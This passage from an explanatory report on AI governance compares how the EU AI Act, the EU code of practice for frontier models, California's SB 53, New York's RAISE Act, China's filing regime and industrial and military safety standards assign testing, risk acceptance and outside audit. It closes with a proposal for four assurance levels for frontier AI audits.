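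AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. If a medical device already needs assessment by a notified body, that assessment also covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

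A substantial modification requires a new assessment under either procedure. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission can also move any of the seven self-assessed categories to the notified-body procedure without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

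### The postponement of 2026

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament had backed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU's Official Journal published the amendment as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July, nine days before the first original deadline.

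The amendment's two main reasons are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks. National authorities designate notified bodies, so these delays also contribute to a shortage of notified bodies, which the amendment does not cite. Some member states are behind in setting up the authorities needed for AI-enabled medical devices, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

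Without harmonised standards, companies selling biometric systems would have had to go to notified bodies, as would some manufacturers that could otherwise have assessed their own products. But some countries would not have been ready to designate any of these bodies. To ease the problem, the amendment lets notified bodies that already work under product laws assess the AI in those products if their existing approval covered certain requirements in the AI Act. They have 18 months, until late January 2028, to apply for designation under the Act.

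The postponement also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a face recognition system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launches in January 2028 needs one. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

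The amendment also gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, new responsibility for high-risk systems that need outside assessment and that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission delegates each assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can be removed immediately for poor work. This arrangement will mainly concern biometric systems, because AI in regulated products mostly falls outside it. It partly addresses LawAI's objection to developers hiring their own assessors, since the provider applies to the Commission instead of choosing a notified body, but the provider still pays the notified body directly.

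### A frontier model under the EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their use, so a frontier model, which has many uses, is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

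The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code written by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, shows developers how to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety chapter. The Commission has endorsed the code as adequate, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

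Suppose a company that has signed the code plans to launch its strongest model yet on 1 March 2027. At least two weeks before the launch, it must have a final framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk. The company starts by identifying the model's risks, and it must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, which it can express as a verbal rating such as "moderate".

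Next, the company compares the results with acceptance criteria it has set itself (Measure 4.1). For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also explain why applying the criteria keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model and users getting round the safeguards.

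The margin can change the result. Suppose the company sets its limit at 50 per cent success on a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the model scores 44 per cent. If its testers think skilled attackers with better tools could add ten percentage points, the company should treat the model as over the limit. But the code does not specify the limit or the size of the margin, and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Two companies with different limits could therefore both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

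Under Measure 4.2, the company may release a model, develop it further or use it, even internally, only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. This is stricter than a rule that applies only to public launches, but the company itself decides in each case whether the risks are acceptable.

### What outside testers and the AI Office do

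Independent external evaluators must also test the model (Appendix 3.5). The code defines them as people or organisations that are independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management, and free from its control when they reach their conclusions. A strict reading could exclude a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer. The evaluators must get enough time, information and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Evaluators who started on 1 February would have exactly 20 business days before a 1 March launch, which would leave the company no time to act on their findings.

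One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur. The developer makes this comparison itself. The reference can be a model released before the code was published, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company's most capable new model should rarely qualify, but the code lets developers ignore minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Such gains could add up if each model became the reference for the next.

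The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. To keep February free for testing, the company in the example would have to open its call by 4 January. If nobody suitable came forward, it could still launch, but it would have to treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when judging the risk.

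The company sends all this to the AI Office in a model report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company made its decision, including whether the external evaluators influenced it. The report must also contain the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from the evaluators. The AI Office can use this material to check the company's claims, but it receives the material too late to check much before the launch.

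Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 March in this example. In the meantime, it supplies an interim report, which must contain the justification and information about any wider changes in systemic risk but can leave out the detailed test results and the evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks after the launch, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument but not most of the supporting evidence.

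Under the code, the developer decides whether to accept the evidence, external evaluators test the model, and the AI Office is notified. A bad result from an external evaluator may lead the developer to delay release, but the code does not give the evaluator a veto.

After launch, the company must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. If a planned change to the model calls for an update, the company must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

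### Who decides inside the company, and whom it consults

Measure 8.1 requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk clearly among their staff and boards. One way to comply is for a board committee to oversee risk management while the executives in charge of research or products take responsibility for the risks their work creates. Another executive, with no responsibility for those activities, supports and monitors them. Someone such as the head of internal audit advises the board on whether the arrangements are adequate.

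This partly separates the people who build a model from the people who check its risks, but the code does not assign the final decision to either group or give the executive who monitors risk the power to block a release. A head of product could launch a model over that executive's objection without breaking Measure 8.1, as long as the company had found the risk acceptable under its own procedure. The AI Office might learn of the disagreement if the company's account of its decision is candid.

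People outside the company have even less say. In the code's opening principles, companies recognise that they should consider people likely to be affected by a model, and that there is value in involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society". The operative parts list community consultations as one way a company might gather information (Measure 3.1) and regular dialogue with affected people as an example of monitoring after release (Measure 3.5). The company's framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its release decisions (Measure 1.1), so a company that gives them no influence can comply by saying so.

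### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can order

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 55 if their models pose systemic risk, but they have to show compliance another way.

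Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information and evaluate a model directly or through experts. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

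In July, the European Parliament and Council used the amendment to give the AI Office new powers over products that companies build on their own models, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The office can inspect premises in the EU, demand access to these products and take them off the market. It must share its preliminary findings before formally finding that a company has broken the rules, and it can accept binding promises from the company instead. If the company disobeys the office's decision, the penalty can reach 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

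The AI Office can recall a model, which may lead some companies to consult it earlier than the code requires. The strength of this incentive depends on how quickly the office can evaluate a model. A recall is also of little use once a developer has published the model's weights.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law leaves the decision to deploy a model to the developers, but the framework must explain how they set thresholds, how they use third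 parties and how they review the results when making that decision.

The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its launch. The largest companies must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played, although the law does not require outside evaluation. The companies also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

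Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a company breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law gives no official the power to block a model's release. A developer that honestly discloses a weak framework and follows it faces little risk of a penalty, even if its reasons for accepting a risk are poor. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and agree that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation.

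New York adopted a law close to SB 53 after first passing a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments dropped the prohibition, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

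New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. They must report safety incidents, generally within 72 hours, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but AI governance researcher Josephine Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that the law does not require them to have an outside assessment. A developer that hires "cursory tick-box consultants" meets this disclosure requirement as fully as one that hires rigorous evaluators.

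### Should New York require outside assessment?

Schwab's main argument for a requirement is based on the incentives the RAISE Act creates. The Act penalises companies for departing from their own frameworks, so a company that promises little runs less legal risk than one that promises a lot. Suppose one developer promises to have two outside teams attack its safeguards before every launch, while another promises only to "consider" outside testing. If each uses one team, only the first has broken the law, although both have taken the same precautions.

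Schwab would require outside assessors to verify that the company follows its framework, repeat its tests of the model's capabilities, attack its safeguards and judge whether the framework is adequate. The last check comes closest to accepting the evidence, because it lets an outsider challenge how much risk the company considers tolerable. Confidentiality agreements could not keep the findings from the regulator. Assessments would take place before very large training runs, around deployment and after serious incidents.

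Schwab is also concerned about harms that the law leaves out. The law's definition of catastrophic risk focuses on a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Widespread fraud could cost more than $1 billion over a year without any one incident reaching the threshold. An assessor who checked only for catastrophic risk could approve a model without considering fraud.

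The case against an early requirement begins with what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Their concern also applies to compulsory assessment in New York, though they do not argue against it. If the state wrote detailed audit rules now, companies might spend years preparing for tests that no longer measured the most important dangers.

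Schwab concedes that New York's new office lacks the necessary expertise and that no authoritative standard exists for judging a framework. Assessors would also need access to sensitive systems, which creates security risks. A poor assessment might do harm if the public took it as proof that a model was safe.

One of Schwab's examples shows that requiring an outside assessor is not enough. Arthur Andersen was the outside auditor of the energy company Enron, but it also sold Enron consulting services and had reason to keep its client happy. Schwab proposes that an independent body accredit assessors and that developers be allowed to choose their own only during a transition of perhaps 18 months. But Schwab does not specify who would choose and pay the assessors after that, so the proposal does not resolve LawAI's objection.

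The objections are much stronger against some of the four checks than others. Outside teams can already repeat capability tests and attack safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Fable 5. Companies that have signed the EU code must already arrange external evaluations, so a similar duty in New York would probably cost them little. It would also produce the kind of evidence that Singer and colleagues want policymakers to have.

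Before anyone can judge whether a framework is adequate, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Schwab would have the law require a judgment of adequacy now and have the office develop minimum criteria later. Until it did, private assessors would have to invent their own. New York could avoid this by first requiring outside tests and having the results sent to the state, then requiring a judgment of adequacy once public criteria exist. In the meantime, developers would still decide whether to release their systems, but the state would no longer have to rely on their account of the evidence.

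### China's security assessment and filing

China gives the state a larger role. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or purely internal use. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

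A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, describes how to do the assessment. The provider can carry it out or hire someone else. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

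The filing procedure works more like approval than notification. The CAC's provincial office reviews the application and may test the model before the national office does its own review. Companies generally wait until the filing is complete before they open a service to the public. By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 services that had completed the process. Apps that use an already filed model can go through a simpler local registration.

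Unlike the EU code, China's rules therefore include numerical acceptance criteria that the developer did not set. The limit on unnecessary refusals also stops a company from passing by making its model refuse almost everything. But the thresholds mostly concern the content of answers, including political content, so a model could meet all of them and still be able to write working exploits like those in Anthropic's June tests. The system shows that a state can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but it is much weaker evidence that a state can judge catastrophic risks. It also gives one authority power over both the safety of chatbots and the political views they may express.

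### The regimes compared

The table shows what the law requires at release and the main powers authorities have afterwards. It shows the EU's high-risk rules as they will apply from December 2027 and August 2028, and New York's rules as they will apply from January 2027.

| Regime | Who tests | Whose acceptance release requires | Whom the developer informs | Who can stop or withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
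| EU high-risk systems, internal control | Developer | Developer | Public authorities, through an EU database for most Annex III uses | National authorities or the AI Office, after release |
| EU high-risk systems, notified body | Developer, and the notified body if the developer's tests are inadequate | Developer and notified body | Notified body, before release | Notified body, by refusing a certificate; authorities, after release |
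| EU frontier models, under the code of practice | Developer and, with two exceptions, external evaluators | Developer | AI Office, by release or up to 15 business days later | AI Office, after release |
| California, SB 53 | Developer; outside testing is optional | Developer | The public, by release; Office of Emergency Services, on internal use and incidents | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek penalties |
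| New York, amended RAISE Act | Developer; outside testing is optional | Developer | The public; Department of Financial Services, on incidents | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| China, public generative AI services | Developer or a firm it hires; regulators may also test | Developer and, in practice, the CAC | CAC offices, before release | CAC, before and after release |

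## How standards and certification schemes assign the decision

The EU's notified bodies and the verification organisations proposed in the United States borrow from certification, which other industries have used for decades. One organisation writes a standard, another checks a product or company against it, and a third checks that the second is competent.

### The chain of trust

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, publish ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certifier such as the British company BSI audits an organisation against the standard and issues a certificate. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, assesses whether BSI is competent to do so. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI was the first certifier to receive UKAS accreditation for this standard.

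Accreditation bodies like UKAS check one another to achieve mutual recognition, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. IAF (2026), until recently one of their two worldwide associations, describes these peer evaluations, which follow the standard ISO/IEC 17011. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has been at the top of the system since January 2026, while regional groups still support the evaluations.

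UKAS examines BSI's competence but does not repeat its audits. BSI checks whether its client meets the standard, but not whether the standard is strict enough. If a standard omits a danger, the certifier and the accreditation body can both work carefully and still miss it.

BSI votes on international standards as the UK's national standards body, and it also sells customers the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate itself. It can therefore help write the requirements and then earn money from checking them, although this doesn't show that it is a lenient auditor.

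### Keeping the decision apart from the tests

ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes or services. The certifier evaluates the product, reviews the evaluation, and then decides whether to grant a certificate. The reviewer must not have taken part in the evaluation, according to the text quoted by ANAB, a US accreditation body. European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) confirms that the same rule applies to whoever makes the decision. One person may both review and decide, so the process requires at least two people.

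Suppose a certifier has to judge whether an AI model's safeguards meet a standard. An engineer attacks the safeguards for six weeks and reports that they held. Because the engineer designed the attacks, he or she has good reason to believe they were thorough. A colleague who reads the report without having worked on the tests may notice that nobody tried attacks in languages other than English, and can refuse the certificate until somebody does.

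The person who reviews an evaluation needs its full results. ANAB considers a review impossible by definition without complete information about the evaluation, for example when the reviewer has only an existing certificate. By the same reasoning, a certifier that had seen only a developer's published summary of its tests could not review them properly.

A committee may make the decision. One certifier asked European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, whether such a committee should include the certifier's own certified clients for balance. The association replied that clients cannot take part because they would have a direct conflict of interest. The committee does not have to represent different interests, but its members must be competent and impartial.

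ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to have a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, often a committee, in which no single interest may predominate. The certifier's own staff count as one interest. The certifier must identify and invite the parties with a significant interest, according to European Accreditation's *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality*. If a certifier for AI models followed this rule, a consumer group could sit on the committee and object that the certifier was too close to its clients, but its seat would not give it a vote on any certificate.

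These rules are stricter than the usual practice at AI companies, where the person who accepts the evidence works for the developer. But the tester and the decider still work for the same certifier. Giving the two jobs to different people protects against engineers who overrate their own tests, but does much less to stop a certifier from approving a system because it is afraid of losing a client.

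A revision of ISO/IEC 17065 reached its final draft in 2026. DIN, the German standards body, calls the revision comprehensive (DIN, 2026), while DAkkS, the German accreditation body, expected only limited amendments (*Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards*). DIN lists changes to terminology, references and the handling of risks and opportunities, none of which concerns who makes the decision.

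### What an AI management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 17065 would be the natural basis for certifying an AI model as a product. The best-known AI certificate, under ISO/IEC 42001, instead covers a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself and correct problems.

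Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) justifies special competence criteria for auditors on the grounds that this certification market is new. A certifier in a new market could easily send an auditor who is expert in quality management but knows very little about machine learning.

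ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) covers conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors need, their access to a client's documents, and how a certifier suspends or withdraws a certificate. A binding annex deals with how long an audit must last. Audit length matters because certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to make an audit cheaper is to spend fewer days on it.

A better auditor would still examine an organisation's management system. IEC (2025) describes the activity as certifying such systems for organisations that provide, develop or use AI. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the organisation could be a single department, so a certificate for a company's customer-service team might not cover the laboratory that trains the company's models.

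Even a certificate for the whole company would not show that a particular model is safe to release. Suppose a developer is certified in January with a procedure that requires a risk assessment and a named executive's signature for every new model. In June it finishes a model that can write working exploits. Staff assess the risk as serious, but the executive signs because the company's own criteria allow it. An auditor can later confirm that the assessment took place and that the right person signed, but not that the executive should have signed, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the organisation to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

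The certificate is still useful because a company with no record of who accepted a risk, or on what evidence, would struggle to pass the audit, and a regulator that later investigates an accident will want those records. ISO (2025) also expects that certifiers can combine management audits with wider schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. A product scheme for frontier models would need a standard that states what the model itself must achieve, including how much risk may remain. The certifier could then decide whether a model met the standard, but whoever wrote it would already have made the harder choice of what to require.

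### Who votes on the standards

National standards bodies such as BSI and DIN, each representing a country, vote on ISO standards. A draft becomes an international standard only if at least 75 per cent of the national bodies casting a vote approve it, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC 17065. If 40 bodies vote, 30 must approve the draft, so 11 votes against would block it. Other international organisations, including non-governmental ones, can take part in the technical work through a formal liaison, but they cannot vote on the draft.

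A company has no vote of its own, but it can pay its employees to serve on national committees. Industry experts dominate ISO's technical committees, as Hadfield and Clark complained. A patients' association could also apply to join a national committee, but it would need someone able to spend months on drafts about data quality. Giving each country one vote at the end does little to correct that imbalance, because the experts have already written the text.

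The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC develop the standards for the EU AI Act, and national bodies again take the formal vote. These standards can let a provider of biometric systems avoid a notified body. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that only the quality management standard had passed its formal vote by 10 July 2026, and it was still awaiting publication. After publication, the European Commission must also adopt a standard as harmonised before it has its special legal effect.

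The others were further behind:

| Subject of the standard | Status on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved in the formal vote, publication expected that summer |
| Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | Consultation over, comments being processed before a new vote |
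| Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

The standard closest to completion covers how a provider organises its work. The standards on risk management and bias, which bear more directly on what a system may do to people, had not yet reached a final vote. Members of the public can comment on a draft during consultation, but the committee decides what to do with the comments.

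### More independence for greater dangers

Certification under ISO/IEC 17065 requires the same separation between the tester and the person who decides on certification for a kettle as for a pressure vessel. Some safety standards instead require greater separation as the danger increases.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor before the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours. The level also determines the minimum independence of the assessor who judges whether the system is safe enough.

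At level 1, an independent person is enough. This can be a colleague from the same department who took no part in the work and has no direct responsibility for it. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter choice is more appropriate if the team has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is unusually complex or new. A developer of frontier models would find it hard to justify the more lenient choice on any of these grounds.

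Even at the highest level, IEC 61508 does not always require a third-party assessor. It calls for an "independent organisation", but its notes allow a company to use its own specialists if their management and resources are separate from those of the development team. The assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, but under the standard this recommendation is not a public licence.

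An AI company could adopt this principle fairly easily. A small update to a model might need only a colleague's assessment, while a model with strong capabilities in biology would need one from an outside organisation. Choosing the level is harder. Engineers derive a safety integrity level from how much a safety function has to reduce a known risk, and nobody can yet estimate nearly as precisely how often a frontier model's safeguards would fail against determined attackers.

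### Rank and risk in the US military

IEC 61508 regulates who assesses the evidence. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a system safety standard that the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) amended, focuses more on who accepts the risk. It defines acceptable risk as whatever "the appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further mitigation. The definition sets no numerical limit, so the choice of authority is unusually important.

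The process begins with two estimates for each hazard. Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and critical if it could, for example, cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. Probability runs from frequent to improbable over the life of one item, with a further category for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Together they give a risk level:

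| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Department policy then matches the risk level to the rank of the official who can accept it, as quoted in a presentation published by NDIA (2015), a US defence industry association. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, the senior procurement official of a service such as the Army. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

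In an invented example, an army wants a driverless supply truck whose software sometimes fails to notice a person walking behind it. The accident could kill, so its severity is catastrophic. Tests suggest a 1 in 500 chance that a given truck will kill someone this way during its life. The example scale in the standard's appendix classes anything from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 as occasional, and catastrophic severity with occasional probability makes the risk high. Only the acquisition executive can accept a high risk, not the programme manager or the programme executive officer, and the user representative must agree.

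The engineers now add a second sensor, and further tests lower the estimated chance to 1 in 20,000. The standard classes that probability as "remote", which reduces the risk to "serious". The programme executive officer may accept a serious risk, but the user representative must still agree. The programme manager could accept the risk alone only if the chance fell below one in a million. Telling soldiers to stay away from the back of the truck might lower the estimate, but the standard does not allow the team to record a hazard as eliminated because of training, warnings or protective equipment.

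If the army buys 1,000 trucks and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a death, the chance of at least one death is about 5 per cent. The standard reflects this by describing a remote hazard as unlikely for a single item but reasonably to be expected across a fleet. The official who accepts the risk should therefore know how many trucks the army plans to buy. For an AI model with millions of users, the number of uses matters even more.

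The user representative must be equal in rank to the person accepting the risk, so a general's decision needs the agreement of another general or an equivalent official. This prevents the person accepting the risk from ordering a junior officer to agree. During trials, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people, equipment and surroundings at risk. The rule also applies before the first exposure to a known hazard, which may come in a test rather than in service. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a developer's internal use of a new model.

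Few schemes give the people at risk as much say as this one, though the soldiers who walk behind the truck do not vote themselves; their command represents them. Civilians who live beside the road have no representative, even though the engineers must consider hazards to the public. The arrangement works because an army's existing chain of command can name a representative. No comparable body represents everyone a general-purpose AI model might harm.

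An AI version of the table would need more categories at the top, because the current top severity category begins at one death or $10 million and so covers both a truck that might kill one soldier and a model that might help someone kill thousands. It would also need someone other than the developer to check the estimates near each boundary. The programme office has an interest in a lower estimate, since reducing a hazard's estimated probability from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100 sends the decision to a less senior official.

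### Agreement in British defence projects

For defence projects under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022), the contractor, the project safety manager and the safety panel agree that the evidence meets the criteria, which require each risk to be either broadly acceptable, or tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The panel then endorses major updates of the safety case, the safety manager authorises them, and one project member with formally delegated responsibility accepts them.

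If the truck were British, the contractor could not declare it safe alone, and the ministry's safety manager could not claim agreement while the contractor still had doubts. The parties should settle early in the project how they will reach agreement, before either side knows the results. According to the procedure, leaving this until later often causes delays and extra cost. The process also draws on independent auditors' reports, and if the project does not follow independent specialist advice, the official responsible for the whole programme must be told.

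Users have a weaker position than in the American scheme. In many cases the parties should take "due cognisance" of users and regulators, but the procedure does not list users among those who must agree. According to the procedure, military necessity sometimes exposes personnel to risks that would be unacceptable in civilian operations. Decisions to accept such risks must be referred through a formal process to someone senior enough to make them.

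Two features of the ministry's procedure would be useful for AI companies. It requires a review of the whole system's combined risk as well as of each hazard, and AI developers have no settled method for reviewing combined risk. It also does not accept a limited project budget as a reason to leave a risk unreduced, so a developer following it could not justify a weak filter by saying the safety team had run out of money.

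### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

No standard for frontier AI yet ties the depth of outside scrutiny to the danger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would at least let readers know how strong a conclusion an audit can support. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could expect more work if companies adopted the levels, though the authors are frank about how little the cheaper audits can show.

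| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor could support | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with some filters switched off; a little internal information | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in one system | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
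| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | At least several months | The company's tests hold up and it followed its procedures, in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Conclusions about the whole company are highly likely to be true | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
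| AAL-4, very high | Full access plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | The company complies, even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in the necessary protections. They thought AAL-3 was possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, again with heavy investment.

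The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. At AAL-1 the company describes its training process and the auditor largely believes it. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers are using. At AAL-3 the auditor can track the company's computing power to look for large undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes the company will cheat if it can, and borrows from the methods states use to verify arms control treaties.

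The auditor's independence rises with its access, much as independence does in IEC 61508. An AAL-1 auditor makes ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, staff would have to wait before moving between the auditor and the company, and the auditor could not depend too heavily on one client for revenue. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, partly because auditors might have to see secret national security information.

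Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as well as models, because an accurate report on one product can mislead people about the rest of the company. They call one version of this mistake portfolio blindness. In June 2026, for example, an auditor could have tested Claude Fable 5 with its filter and reported that most attacks failed. That finding would not have applied to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Another auditor might approve the public product's defences but overlook poor security around the model's weights, which thieves could steal and run without the filter.

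Auditing a whole company takes time, and the developer may replace a model before the audit ends. A four-month AAL-2 audit that began when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June would have ended in October, after Anthropic had replaced the model in September. Its conclusions about Fable 5 would have been mostly out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different intervals. Auditors would study things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review each release or serious incident when it happens, and use automated monitoring to look for changes in between. A finding would lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer held.

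### What the auditor's opinion would decide

Auditors at any of these levels would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice, but they would not approve releases. In one of the paper's sample conclusions for AAL-2, the auditor reproduced the company's tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". This means that the tests were real and that the people who were supposed to accept the evidence did so on that basis. If the company's threshold were lax by industry standards, the auditor could report that, but the company could still launch.

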